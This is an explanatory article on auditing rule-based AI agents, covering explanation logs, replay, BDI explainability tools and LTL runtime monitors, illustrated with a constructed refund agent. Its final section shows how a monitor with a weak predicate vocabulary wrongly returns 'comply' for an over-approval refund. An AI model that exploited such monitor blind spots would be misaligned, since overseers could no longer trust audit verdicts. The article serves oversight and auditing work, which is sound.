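# Explanation logs and diagnostic vocabularies for auditing rule-based AI agents

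## Rule-based agents and what an audit of one asks

A *rule-based agent* is a program that chooses its actions using explicit condition-action rules or readable branching code, whether written by people or a language model. Since the 1970s, people have built such programs to identify the bacteria behind infections, interpret chemical measurements, manage air traffic and make business decisions. Anyone who can read the rules can see which conditions lead to which actions, so these agents look easy to audit, certainly easier than a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many learned numbers.

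Auditing an agent is narrower than reading its rules. A third party takes a stated question about the agent's conduct, such as whether it refunded anything over 200 in March without a person's approval, and reaches a verdict. The auditor can rarely answer such a question from the rules alone. They also need a record of which rules the agent applied to which facts, and terms exact enough to turn the question into a test.

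### From facts to an action

The design descends from production systems, a general model of computation that Emil Post proposed in 1943. In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey first published in 1977, Davis and King describe three parts: a set of rules, a data base of current facts, and an interpreter. Later writers mostly call the data base *working memory*. In the pure design, it holds all of the agent's state, so no separate program counter tracks the agent's progress. Each rule pairs a condition, which the interpreter tests against working memory, with an action.

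The interpreter runs a loop. It first matches, testing the rules' conditions against the facts. The rules whose conditions all hold form the *conflict set*. If the set is empty, the agent stops. If it has several members, the interpreter picks one by some policy, which is called conflict resolution. It then *fires* the rule by carrying out its action. Firing usually changes the facts, so the interpreter matches again. Brachman and Levesque (2005) teach the same cycle as recognize, resolve, act.

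Conflict resolution decides which rule fires when the rules leave that choice open. Davis and King list five policies: the interpreter can take the rule that comes first in a fixed order, the rule that matches the highest-ranking data, the most specific rule, the rule that a precedence network puts on top, or the rule that was used most recently or matches the most recent facts. UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution*, a page of notes on the rule language OPS-5, describes a mixed policy in which a rule may fire only once on the same facts and rules that match the newest facts have preference. Under such a policy, two runs with identical rules and facts can fire different rules if the facts arrived in a different order.

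*Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) points out that taking the first matching rule in the text is the simplest choice and a valid one. However, an interpreter that stops at the first match never computes the rest of the conflict set. Some systems do not choose between matching rules. MYCIN, the medical program of the 1970s, generally executed every rule in its conflict set because its designers wanted it to collect all the relevant evidence.

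### A refund agent

A constructed example will make this concrete. A shop uses an agent to decide refund claims by five rules, in priority order:

- R0: If a person has approved the case, refund.
- R1: If the account has a flag, escalate.
- R2: If the amount is over 200, escalate.
- R3: If there is a receipt and at most 30 days have passed, refund.
- R4: Otherwise, deny.

Escalating a case means passing it to a member of staff. The agent resolves conflicts by rule order, so when several rules match, the one with the lowest number fires. The run ends after one rule fires. If a member of staff later approves an escalated case, the agent runs again with the approval among its facts. R4 has no condition, so it matches every case but fires only when no lower-numbered rule matches.

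In an ordinary claim, a customer asks for a refund of 80 on an item bought 12 days ago and has the receipt. The account is not flagged, and nobody has approved the case.

| Rule | Test against working memory | Matches? |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Approval: none | No |
| R1 | Flag: none | No |
| R2 | 80 is not over 200 | No |
| R3 | Receipt: yes; 12 days is within 30 | Yes |
| R4 | No condition | Yes |

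The conflict set is R3 and R4. R3 ranks higher, so it fires and the customer gets the money.

With an approval on file, R0 would have fired regardless of the amount, the flag or the date. The approval is therefore a *sufficient reason* for the refund, meaning a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. It is also minimal, because removing any fact from it would remove that guarantee.

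### Where such agents run now

Business-rule engines are the closest to the textbook design for rule-based agents. Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine* documents a current example, which matches incoming facts to the conditions of rules that a company has defined. Red Hat's *Execution control in the decision engine* explains that when facts fully satisfy a rule, the engine creates an "activation", an object that refers to the rule and the matching facts. The engine places the activation on an agenda, which a conflict resolution strategy then orders. The engine therefore briefly holds much of what an auditor would want to see, though users may not save it.

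Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents use more psychological terms. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey of the field, traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman and to a program called the Procedural Reasoning System, and dates both to 1987. Beliefs correspond roughly to working memory, desires are the goals the agent might pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. The agent has a library of plans, each with a triggering event and preconditions. Several plans may suit the same event, and together they are equivalent to the conflict set. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described a practical interpreter for such agents and an air-traffic management system, OASIS, which was then being tested at Sydney airport. Intentions last, and an agent can suspend one and resume it later. This complicates an audit because the agent may have made the choice that explains an action many cycles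 earlier.

The newest form of rule-based agent is a control program that a language model writes as ordinary code. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) presents Python functions of this kind for steel rolling. The branches in such code serve as rules, and their order resolves conflicts between them.

### Debugging, explaining, auditing

People want explanations from a rule-based agent for different purposes, and the same log can serve several of them. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) proposes a tool that generates separate narratives for developers, software designers and end users from one set of events. The developers' version follows the operation of Jason, the agent language used in the paper, and records when a belief arrives, a goal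 is pending, the agent selects a plan or an intention starts to run. Developers use it to find and fix bugs. The designers' version is written in the first person and states what the agent believed and which desire it committed to. The end users' version is intended to add terms from the application domain.

A *faithful explanation* reports what actually produced the decision. An explanation can be clear and plausible without being faithful. Suppose a customer's receipt is legible and the refund agent denies the claim on day 45 because the date triggered R4, but the shop writes that the receipt was illegible. The customer will understand the letter, but it gives the wrong reason for the denial.

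An auditor needs more than faithfulness, because the result must be credible to people who do not trust the operator. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as using the available evidence to reconstruct an agent's behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. The paper distinguishes this from auditability, which requires that a system produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. An agent with perfectly legible rules may therefore still have poor auditability.

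An audit also needs a precise question. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) adapts the preconditions of an assurance engagement, a review in which a practitioner checks a statement against suitable criteria. Four things must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period in scope, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. Zhao's example is a firm that states "a person approves every external email". The checkable version says that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a person must have approved that permission before the email was sent. This claim is narrower than the original, since it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover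 a batch, but someone other than the firm can check it.

### What the rules leave open

An auditor can partly answer the question about March from the five refund rules alone. Only R0 and R3 lead to refunds, and R2 outranks R3 for any amount over 200, so a refund over 200 can come only through R0. As written, the agent never refunds more than 200 unless its facts include an approval.

Even that modest result depends on the order of the rules. Taken by itself, R3 gives a refund to anyone who has a receipt and comes within 30 days, whatever the amount. Because R3 applies only when the earlier rules fail, it also requires that there be no approval, no flag, and an amount of at most 200. Davis and King call this dependence on the failure of earlier rules *implicit context*. If R2 and R3 are swapped, the agent will pay out 250 on day 12 with no person involved, although the wording of every rule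 is unchanged. The psychologist Allen Newell used this effect deliberately. Davis and King report that his simulations of how people search their memory for a symbol included programs that differed only in the order of two rules and behaved very differently.

A reader can work through five rules by hand, but larger sets are harder. Davis and King write that even for very simple tasks, the overall behaviour may not be evident from a review of the rules. This is because rules never call each other and interact only through the facts they leave in working memory, which any other rule may use. This makes rules easy to add and remove, but it also means that a reader has to keep the whole of memory in mind and scan the whole rule set at every cycle.

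Their example is a small program by Donald Waterman that adds two single-digit numbers. Written as an ordinary procedure, it takes five short lines. The rule-based version starts with five rules, but it needs an odd marker symbol to keep one of them from firing again, and it writes new rules as it runs. Computing 4 + 2 adds seven rules to the front of the set, where they take priority. An auditor who opened the program afterwards would read a different rule set from the one the run started with. Most rule sets do not rewrite themselves, but staff edit them, which creates the same problem. Zhao asks for identifiers in the run records that match the versions in force, so that an auditor can check a claim that the deployed agent is the documented one.

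The text of the rules also can't reveal whether the facts they test are true. R0, for example, tests a field in working memory. If a faulty script put "approved" in that field, R0 fires as it should even though no person has approved anything. Outcomes don't help much either, since a refund of 80 is compatible with both R0 and R3, and an escalation with both R1 and R2. Zhao makes the general point that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did.

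### The record and the terms of the question

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states, events and actions of a run. For the ordinary claim above, it might contain the claim's arrival, its five facts and the refund. An *explanation log* is a trace that also records, for each decision, the facts used, the rules that matched, the rule that fired and why the interpreter selected it. For this claim, the log would add that R3 and R4 matched on those facts and that R3 fired because it ranks above R4. An auditor can also use recorded inputs for *replay*, which means running the agent or its environment again to check that the recorded decisions recur.

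A *predicate* is a statement about a state, event or run that a defined test makes true or false. "The amount is over 200" is a predicate, but "The agent treated the customer fairly" becomes one only when someone supplies a test for fairness. The *diagnostic vocabulary* of an audit is the set of predicates in which people can state questions and findings about the agent. The refund rules provide a small vocabulary: approval, flag, amount, receipt and days. The question about March also needs the predicates that a *person* gave the approval and that it came *before* the refund. An auditor who uses only the agent's terms can ask whether the approval field was full when R0 fired, but the answer doesn't establish that a person approved the refund beforehand.

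"Explanation log" and "diagnostic vocabulary" are descriptive phrases, not the established terms of any one school, and related work uses other names. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, Sharif writes that no standard exists for how autonomous agents should log their activities, and proposes a format. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes something close to an explanation log. In its design, a supervising program called the meta-agent accepts or rejects every change its subagents propose to the shared state. When it rejects a change, it logs which invariant (a condition that must always hold) the change would have broken. When it accepts one, it logs the new state and a proof that all the invariants still hold.

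The *verifier* is the program or person that answers the audit's question by applying a fixed decision rule to the records or to the agent's code. It returns a *verdict* of comply, violate or undecidable, where undecidable means that the available records are not enough to answer the question. Nian and colleagues use these three outcomes for policies that a machine can check. Zhao, whose claims each cover many actions, uses "supported" in place of comply and "contradicted" in place of violate.

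For the refund agent, the verifier checks each March refund over 200 for a person's approval with an earlier date. If every such refund has one and the list of refunds is complete, the verdict is comply. If even one lacks an approval and the record of approvals is complete, the verdict is violate. If the shop's system stores approvals without their dates, the verdict is undecidable, however many other entries the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that when a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide compliance from those records.

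## What a decision log has to record

An operator has to choose the fields of a log before knowing which questions an auditor will ask.

Take a harder claim than the one for 80. A customer wants 250 back for an item she bought 12 days ago. She has the receipt, her account has no flag, and nobody has approved the case. R2, R3 and R4 match, R2 ranks highest, and the agent escalates. A full entry for this decision could look like this:

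| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and clock | Claim C-118; 14 March 2026, 10:32:07 |
| Rule base | Refund rules, version 7 |
| Facts and sources | Amount 250 and purchase date 2 March (order database, 10:32:05); receipt present (image reader, 10:32:06) |
| Facts sought and not found | Approval (case file, 10:32:06, no record); flag (fraud list, 10:32:06, no record) |
| Variable bindings | claim = C-118; amount = 250; days = 12 |
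| Rejected rules | R0, no approval; R1, no flag |
| Conflict set | R2, R3, R4 |
| Rule fired | R2 |
| Reason for preferring it | Lowest number in the conflict set |
| Action and arguments | escalate(C-118, senior refunds desk); completed 10:32:08 |
| Random seed | None; the rules draw no random numbers |

### What an auditor loses without each field

A fact without a source can't support a finding about who did what. If the case file had held an approval, an auditor would need to know whether a staff member or a script put it there. The BDI language Jason attaches sources to beliefs. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) uses Jason logs that record separate events when an agent gains a new belief, when an existing belief gains another source, and when a belief loses one source but keeps others. An auditor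 can use these events to work out which sources still supported a belief when the agent acted on it.

A decision log also has to record when the agent read each fact. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* gives an example from healthcare billing in Arizona. A patient whose last positive drug test was more than 90 days ago is eligible for three "definitive" tests in 90 days, and he takes one on 23 March. On 26 March a simpler test detects opioids, which moves him to a tier that allows one definitive test every seven days, but the clinic orders a second one that same day. A biller who still has the old tier on file will wrongly treat the test as covered. If the log records the tier but not when the agent read it, an auditor can't tell whether the mistake came from an outdated fact or a faulty rule.

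*Variable bindings* are the values that a rule's variables took when it matched. Yan and colleagues use the example of a toy robot that fetches beer for its owner, with a daily limit of 10. One rule defines "too much" as a count above the limit. When "too much" is true, the robot refuses and explains that it may not give more than 10 beers a day. Read literally, the rule allows an eleventh beer, because 10 is not above 10. This mistake would be obvious from a log entry with the bindings count = 11 and limit = 10, but not from one that recorded only that "too much" was true.

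The conflict set shows what else the agent could have done. Suppose the shop's management wants to know how many March claims would have been paid automatically without the 200 limit. They can count the entries in which R2 fired and R3 was also in the conflict set, but not if the log records only the winning rule. The log still needs the winning rule, because the number of escalations alone doesn't show how many customers were sent to staff because of the fraud list.

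Recording why R2 was preferred adds little here, since the rule order is fixed and anyone with the rule base can look it up. It matters much more under a policy that favours rules matching the newest facts, where an auditor also needs a record of which facts arrived last.

A decision log has to record an action's arguments and its result. R3 permits a refund, but an auditor also has to know how much the agent paid and to which card. Jason's logs record when an agent triggers an external action separately from when the action finishes or fails. If the refund agent's log recorded only the trigger, an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the money had moved.

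If the log records the rule-base version, an auditor can check whether the agent followed the rules in force at the time. If staff swapped R2 and R3 on 20 March, a claim for 250 would be escalated on 14 March and an identical one paid on 21 March, and both decisions would be correct under their own version. For some agents, recording the version at start-up is not enough. Jason agents can gain and lose plans during a run, so the logs have an event for each change.

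The log needs the clock reading because R3 counts days. If a claim arrives on day 30 and waits overnight in a queue, the agent denies it, and the clock reading shows that the customer filed on time but the agent processed the claim late. The refund agent doesn't need a random seed, but if the shop made it send one claim in fifty to staff as a spot check, the seed would let an auditor confirm that a particular customer was picked at random.

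### Missing facts and losing rules

The customer with the 250 claim will probably ask why she was not paid. The entry supports two answers: R0 would have paid her if there had been an approval, and R3 matched but ranks below R2. Both answers depend on things that did not happen, and an ordinary trace leaves those out.

A missing fact is hard to record well. Many rule languages, including Jason and the logic language Prolog, use *negation as failure*, which means the interpreter treats a statement as false when it can't prove it. "No approval" can therefore mean that the agent searched the case file and found nothing, or that the file was unavailable and the search returned nothing. In the second case a manager may well have approved the refund, but the rules behave the same way in both, so the entry lists the search and its result as well as the missing fact.

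An auditor with a complete list of facts, including absences, could work out the rejected rules later. However, an interpreter that stops at the first match would never have tested R3 or R4 on this claim, so its log should mark them as "not tested". Listing them as matched would record tests that never ran, even though a later check would show that both rules match.

### From MYCIN's commands to BDI agents

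Programs have answered such questions from a record of rule use for about fifty years. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could establish it, and asked the physician for facts it could not derive. If the physician typed WHY in response to a question, MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions already established, and the conclusion the rule would support. Typing WHY again moved one step up, to the rule that needed this conclusion. HOW went in the other direction, from a conclusion to the rules used to reach it. Physicians could also ask why MYCIN had not considered a particular organism, and the reply named a rule that could have identified it, along with the condition that had failed.

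Randall Davis, who wrote the survey with King, extended these commands in TEIRESIAS, part of his 1976 doctoral work at Stanford, so that medical experts could repair the rule base themselves. An expert who disagreed with a conclusion could follow the explanations back to the faulty rule and change it, or add a missing one. William Clancey later objected that the rules often left out the medical reasons behind them, but the method of moving up and down a recorded tree of goals and rules survived.

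In a BDI agent, the tree consists of goals, the plans chosen for them, and the subgoals inside those plans. Yan and colleagues define an explanation function for Jason that works much like a repeated WHY. Each logged event carries the number of the intention it belongs to. To explain an event, the function finds the nearest earlier event that created a goal under the same number. It explains fetching the beer by the goal that the owner should have a beer. For an action that serves a subgoal, it returns the subgoal first and, when applied again, the goal above it. It returns no explanation for events with no such goal, such as a new perception. Yan and colleagues call the function quite simple and present it as an example.

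### One run at three levels

Yan and colleagues also formally define how one log yields the separate narratives for developers (the implementation level), designers (the design level) and end users (the domain level). A level consists of a set of event types, a function that links each event to the events explaining it, and a function that maps each event to events one level down. Every design-level or domain-level event must map to at least one event at the level below. Explanations must also be consistent across levels, so if one design-level event explains another, the implementation-level events that the first maps to must explain those that the second maps to.

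The beer robot's refusal can be described at three levels. The implementation narrative records the reasoning cycle, the owner's message, the new goal, the plan options, the selected plan and the outgoing apology. The design narrative records the goal, the lack of an applicable plan for it, and the intention to handle that failure with a plan called "too_much_beer". At the domain level, the robot received a request, verified that the daily limit ruled it out, and refused. The domain-level terms come from a use case, a short description of who wants what from the system and in which steps.

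At the design level, explanations follow fixed links from an action to the intention that explains it, and from the intention to the goal that explains it. If a goal fails, the links lead to the failed intention and then to the failed action. They stop there because the cause may lie in the environment and the agent may not know it. If no plan was applicable, the event includes the conditions that failed to match, which can be used to answer a "why not" question. The example narrative at the implementation level is less useful for such questions because its list of plan options contains only the plan for refusing.

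An auditor who picks the wrong level can also reach a wrong finding. The implementation narrative of the refusal ends with the goal being removed "because the goal is achieved", although the owner has no beer. Yan and colleagues count a goal as achieved when its plan completes successfully, and the plan that sends the apology did complete. An auditor who used achieved goals to count deliveries would therefore count this refusal as a delivery.

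Yan and colleagues evaluated the framework by building a prototype that generates the implementation and design levels and demonstrating it on examples. They only illustrated the domain level, because someone has to collect and add the application knowledge it needs. The prototype shows that software can derive two of the levels from the same log, but not whether auditors reach better verdicts with them.

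### Explanations tied to the plans that ran

A plan in an agent's library may run many times with different values, and it may call itself. An explanation built from the library version can't distinguish between those runs. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues) therefore builds explanations from executed plan instances, meaning plans with their variables filled in and a time attached. For each time step, the trace records the agent's beliefs, the plan instances and the step the agent executed.

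A user can ask why the agent did X at time t, or why it did X at that time rather than an alternative F. The answer is a set of timestamped factors of three kinds: desires, beliefs and *valuings*. A desire is a goal that the action served. A belief is a condition that held, or a condition of another plan that did not hold. A valuing is a preference for one applicable plan over another. If the user names an alternative, the explainer drops the factors that would have supported it equally well, and keeps beliefs and preferences about other plans only if they bear on that alternative. If the trace does not contain X at time t, the answer is empty.

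The test case is a cleaning robot that repeatedly checks locations and carries any garbage to a disposal point. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer lists the robot's active goals and its belief that there was garbage at its location. It also reports that the plan for moving on was unavailable because that plan requires a location without garbage.

With the refund rules, this approach can leave out the part of the answer most useful to the customer. If each rule is treated as a plan for the same event and someone asks why the agent escalated the 250 claim instead of refunding it, the explainer would report that the amount was over 200 and that there was no approval or flag. In the general model, it would also report that R2 took precedence over R3. But Jason takes the first applicable plan in the text, and the Jason version of the explainer covers only earlier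 plans whose conditions failed. It reports preferences only if someone has supplied them separately. Without them, the customer would not find out that R3 matched her claim.

Winikoff and colleagues designed the explainer to omit details when information is missing, and they argue that this may make explanations less detailed but never wrong. The explainer expands a derived belief only when all its premises are explicitly among the agent's beliefs. The beer robot's rule for "too much" counts and compares, so an explanation would cite the predicate without the count and would not show the eleventh beer.

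Winikoff and colleagues evaluate their explainer, a working Prolog program, with only one case study, for which they translated the Jason run by hand. They argue that automatic logging can provide the same information, but they have not yet built the step that converts it. They cite earlier work in which contrastive explanations improved people's trust and understanding more than full ones did. Auditors should be cautious with that result, because a reader's trust in an explanation is a poor guide to whether the agent complied.

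### Storing explanations or replaying inputs

An operator can store the explanation when the agent decides, or keep only the inputs and recompute the decision when someone asks.

Storage is a reason to prefer replay. In AgentSpeaX, the agent sends its beliefs to the explainer with every action, so an agent with 1,000 beliefs that takes 10,000 actions would send ten million belief records. Logging only the changes, as Jason's events do, takes far less space, but someone then has to rebuild the beliefs for the moment in question. Replay can use even less. For the refund agent, the five facts, the clock reading and the rule-base version are enough to recover the bindings, the conflict set, the rule and the chosen action, but not to determine whether the action was completed.

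Replay works only if the log records every input that can affect the decision. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* lists these inputs as language-model outputs, random numbers, clock times, human reviewers' decisions, and the order in which simultaneous proposals are handled. Its formal model puts them into one sequence, the *oracle trace*. Once that sequence is fixed, each step has only one possible successor. The order of simultaneous proposals is easy to overlook because it isn't part of any single agent's inputs.

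The replay program has to feed in the recorded responses to external calls and block the real calls. If it queries the fraud list again, it gets today's answer, and if it calls the payment system again, it may pay the customer twice. The log must therefore contain those responses, which reduces the storage advantage when they are long documents or model outputs.

The two kinds of record also support different findings. An explanation stored at the time is evidence of what happened, provided that nobody has altered or dropped entries since. A replay shows what a given version of the rules does with given inputs. If a replay of the 250 claim under version 7 selects R2 again, this supports the stored entry. If it selects R3, the inputs, the code or the entry must be wrong, and the auditor has to find out which. The full entry for the refund agent takes up about a kilobyte, so the shop has little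 reason not to keep both kinds of record.

### Two logs that an auditor can check or run

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* presents a meta-agent design called Agentic Redux. According to the main text, its log records a new state and a proof for every accepted change, but the formal definition of the log includes neither. In that definition, each entry has an identifier, a time, a tag (approved, rejected or escalated), the proposed action, and a slot for the invariant that blocked the action, which is empty for approved changes.

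A theorem about the whole design guarantees that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every later one. It holds because the meta-agent computes the state that a proposal would produce, tests every invariant on it, and commits the change only if all of them pass. An auditor can also check an individual run. The new state depends only on the old state, the action and the time, and each invariant depends only on the state. Anyone with the initial state, the log and the domain's code can recompute the states in order and test the invariants again, without calling a language model.

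Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A proposes to spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000, and each proposal fits the budget on its own. If the meta-agent checks A's proposal first, it approves the spending and logs the action. B's proposal would then bring the total to $105,000, so the meta-agent rejects it and logs the name of the budget invariant with a message. The meta-agent stops at the first invariant that fails, so B's proposal might have violated others that the log doesn't name. The entry also omits the information B had and any model output behind its proposal, so an auditor can establish why the meta-agent rejected the proposal but not why B made it.

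In a version of the theorem with a human reviewer, the reviewer can commit changes that violate invariants, though the log still records the decision. Aaron Sterling, the paper's author, says that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and that he caught errors in earlier versions. One good reason to recompute a particular run is that doing so does not depend on those proofs.

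*VADAOrchestra* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose log is itself a program. A language model decides which tools to call, and the reasoning tools run fixed programs in a logic language called Vadalog. The log records each call as a rule, with the tool and its arguments on one side and the result on the other. When the model needs to combine results, it writes a new Vadalog rule. A separate engine runs this rule, and the log records it too.

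In the main example from Baldazzi and colleagues, an analyst at a central bank asks whether Bank Gamma has lent more than 25% of its capital to any one party. The two largest borrowers account for 16.375% and 14.375%, so neither exceeds the limit. A language model then looks up who controls them and finds the same fund behind both. It writes rules that add the exposures together, and the engine returns 30.75%, which breaches the limit. The log contains the lookups and the arithmetic, and Baldazzi and colleagues argue that running it on the same data repeats every step without the language model.

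They infer this from how the system builds the log and report no replay test. Their experiments measure the accuracy of answers to 278 questions about anonymised central-bank data. With GPT-4o, VADAOrchestra's answer matched the reference exactly 65% of the time, against 63% for a model that called the same reasoning tools without writing rules. With Llama-3.3-70B, VADAOrchestra did worse than the tool-calling model, at 50% against 58%, mainly because of errors in the rules the model wrote. Some rules had valid syntax but the wrong meaning. A re-run would repeat such an error exactly, though an auditor could at least find and read the faulty rule.

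A faithful re-run also requires the same tools. The logged rule includes a tool's name and arguments but not the version of the program behind it, so a later change to how the bank calculates exposures could alter the result. The log also omits the model's reasons for its choices. In the Bank Gamma example, the model investigated the two borrowers' owners because the borrowers' profiles looked similar. The log shows those lookups but has no entry explaining why the model did not look into a third borrower.

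## From log entries to predicates a verifier can check

Suppose a policy requires every refund over 200 to follow an approval for the same case and amount, and the log contains entries such as "R0 fired on C-204 at 14:21". To decide from these entries whether the agent complied, someone has to define what counts as an approval, state the policy in those terms, and choose a procedure to check it.

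### From an entry to a verdict

The operator starts with an *event schema*, which lists the types of event the log can contain and the fields of each type. In the refund agent's schema, an approval might have fields for the case, the staff member, the time and the approved amount.

A *labelling function* is ordinary code that reads each log entry and returns the predicates that are true there. To decide whether "a person approves 200 on C-204" is true, it might test that the event type is "approve", that the user ID belongs to a member of staff, and that the case and amount match. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, models a run this way, as a sequence of events, each the set of predicates true at that step. The verifier works only with these sets, so a field that no predicate tests can't affect the verdict.

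A formula then states the policy as a condition on the whole sequence. A *monitor*, a small program built from the formula, reads the sets one at a time and returns a verdict.

In this section's example, a customer claims 250. R2 escalates the claim, and a staff member agrees to pay 200. The agent runs again with an approval among its facts. R0 tests only whether a person has approved the case, so it fires, and the agent refunds the full 250.

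| Time on 18 March | Log entry | Predicates true at this entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Claim for 250 on C-204 | None |
| 09:06 | R2 fires; escalate C-204 | C-204 is escalated |
| 14:20 | Staff member 31 approves 200 on C-204 | A person approves 200 on C-204 |
| 14:21 | R0 fires; refund 250 on C-204 | The agent refunds 250 on C-204 |

The agent followed its rules exactly. Whether it complied with the policy is a separate question.

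### Formulas about order and time

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced to the field in 1977, extends ordinary logic with operators about time. This example needs three:

- G p, "always": p holds at this entry and at every later one.
- F p, "eventually": p holds at this entry or at some later one.
- P p, "once in the past": p holds at this entry or at some earlier one.

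For C-204 and the amount 250, the policy becomes:

G (the agent refunds 250 on C-204 → P (a person approves 250 on C-204))

The formula requires that whenever the agent refunds 250 on C-204, a person has already approved that amount on that case. Basic LTL has no variables for cases or amounts, so the verifier makes a copy of the formula for each pair of case and refunded amount over 200 in the log. The log complies if it satisfies every copy.

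A single approval satisfies this formula permanently, so the agent could pay 250 on the same case twice. A shop that wants a fresh approval for every payment needs another operator, "since", to require an earlier approval with no refund after it. The English sentence "every refund follows an approval" fits both formulas, so someone has to decide which one the policy means before the verifier runs.

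### True, false or inconclusive

An LTL formula describes a complete run, which may go on forever, but a verifier has only the part recorded so far. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) handles this by considering every way the run could continue. The formula's value is false if no continuation satisfies it, true if every continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise.

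They argue that using only two values, "true" and "false", would mislead people. Their example is the requirement that nothing bad happen before a program calls its initialisation function. A bad event before the call makes the requirement permanently false, and a call with no earlier bad event makes it permanently true. Until one of these happens, reporting either value would hide the fact that the requirement is still undecided.

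The monitor for C-204 and 250 starts at inconclusive. If it reads an approval of 250, it moves to true and stays there, because "once in the past" will hold at every later entry. If it reads a refund of 250 first, it moves to false and stays there. No other entry changes its state.

Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that builds the smallest deterministic monitor of this kind for any LTL formula. The monitor returns true or false at the earliest entry that determines the verdict. They tried the procedure on a published collection of real-world specifications, and almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. Bollig proves that a monitor never changes a verdict of true or false as the run continues. If the agent pays 250 without an approval of 250, a later approval can't undo the violation.

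For an audit, a verdict of true counts as comply, false as violate, and inconclusive as undecidable. An inconclusive verdict is undecidable because the run isn't over, while other cases are undecidable because the log lacks a field. An auditor should report which reason applies, because waiting can help only with an unfinished run.

### Policies that need a deadline

Even then, waiting for more log entries doesn't always help. For example, a policy might require that every escalated case eventually be answered, or G (escalated → F answered). The agent escalated C-118 on 14 March, and the log shows no answer. The verifier can't return violate, however long it waits, because staff might still answer. Even if staff had answered every case so far, it couldn't return comply, because the next one might never get an answer. The verdict on any finite log is therefore inconclusive.

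Researchers call a finite run *ugly* for a formula if no finite continuation of it gives a verdict of true or false. A run can be inconclusive without being ugly. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the example of "p until q" on a run where only p has held so far. If q holds at the next step, the formula becomes true, and if neither p nor q holds, it becomes false. A formula is *monitorable* if every finite run has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict, so, as *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) notes, a formula with ugly runs is not monitorable.

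Bollig classifies several common forms. The table applies four of them to the shop and assumes that the run has no fixed end.

| Form | Example | Can a finite log show comply? | Can it show violate? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | No refund exceeds 1,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| F p | Staff answer C-118 | Yes | No | Yes |
| p until q | The account stays frozen until a manager reviews it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
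| G F p | The agent keeps refreshing the fraud list forever | No | No | No |

The policy on escalated cases fails for the same reason as the last row, and adding a deadline fixes it. "Staff answer every escalated case within 14 days" becomes G (escalated → F[0, 14 days] answered). The deadline for C-118 is 10:32 on 28 March. If the log has an entry from 29 March and no answer before the deadline, no later entry can meet the deadline, so the verdict is violate. This policy is stricter than the original because an answer on day 15 now violates it.

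The monitor also needs evidence that the deadline has passed. Bollig's timed formulas apply only at events, so a monitor gets the time from the next event's timestamp. If the agent stops running on 20 March and the log has no later entries, the verdict on C-118 stays inconclusive. The shop can prevent this by writing a daily clock entry or adding a final entry when it exports the log.

Time intervals in a policy can also be read in more than one way. Suppose a refund has to come between one hour and 30 days after an approval. A manager approves the refund at 09:00 and again at 13:50, and the agent pays at 14:00. On the more common reading, the 09:00 approval is enough. Bollig's logic measures the interval only from the most recent approval, which is ten minutes old, so the payment violates the policy.

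An "always" policy can still get a verdict of comply if the claim covers a closed period. Once March is over, no continuation can add a March refund, so if the log is complete and contains no violation, the formula is true for March. Bollig's framework allows this verdict because it includes only continuations the system can produce. In one of his examples, every run contains exactly one of two signals, an error or an all-clear. Once the all-clear appears, the monitor can return true for "no error ever occurs", even though the run continues forever.

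### Three verdicts on one refund

Depending on the schema and the vocabulary, the refund of 250 on C-204 can receive any of the three verdicts.

| Approved amount in the log? | Predicate for approvals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A person approves this amount on this case | Violate |
| No | A person approves this amount on this case | Undecidable |
| Yes or no | A person approves this case | Comply, which is wrong |

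If the log contains the approved amount, the labelling function finds an approval of 200 at 14:20 but none of 250. The monitor is therefore still in the inconclusive state when it reads the refund of 250 at 14:21. It then moves to false, and the verdict is violate.

If the schema for approvals has only the case, the staff member and the time, the labelling function can't determine whether anyone approved 250, so it should return "unknown" for that predicate. If it returned false whenever the field was absent, much as negation as failure does, every refund over 200 would count as a violation, including those that a manager approved in full. With "unknown", the verifier has to check both values. The refund complies if the staff member approved 250 and doesn't if they approved any other amount, so the verdict is undecidable.

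If the vocabulary has only "a person approves this case", the formula requires only that some approval of C-204 come before any refund over 200 on it. The monitor reads the approval at 14:20, moves to true, and returns the verdict "comply". The log may well contain the amount of 200, but no predicate tests it. The monitor has correctly checked a weaker policy than the one in the question, and its output does not show the difference.

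The wrong verdict of "comply" does the most harm because it gives the auditor no reason to look further. An auditor who gets "undecidable" knows that something is missing and can ask the staff member or look for an email. R0 treats any approval as enough, so an auditor who takes the vocabulary straight from the agent's rules will miss the mistake that the agent made.

### The schema proposition

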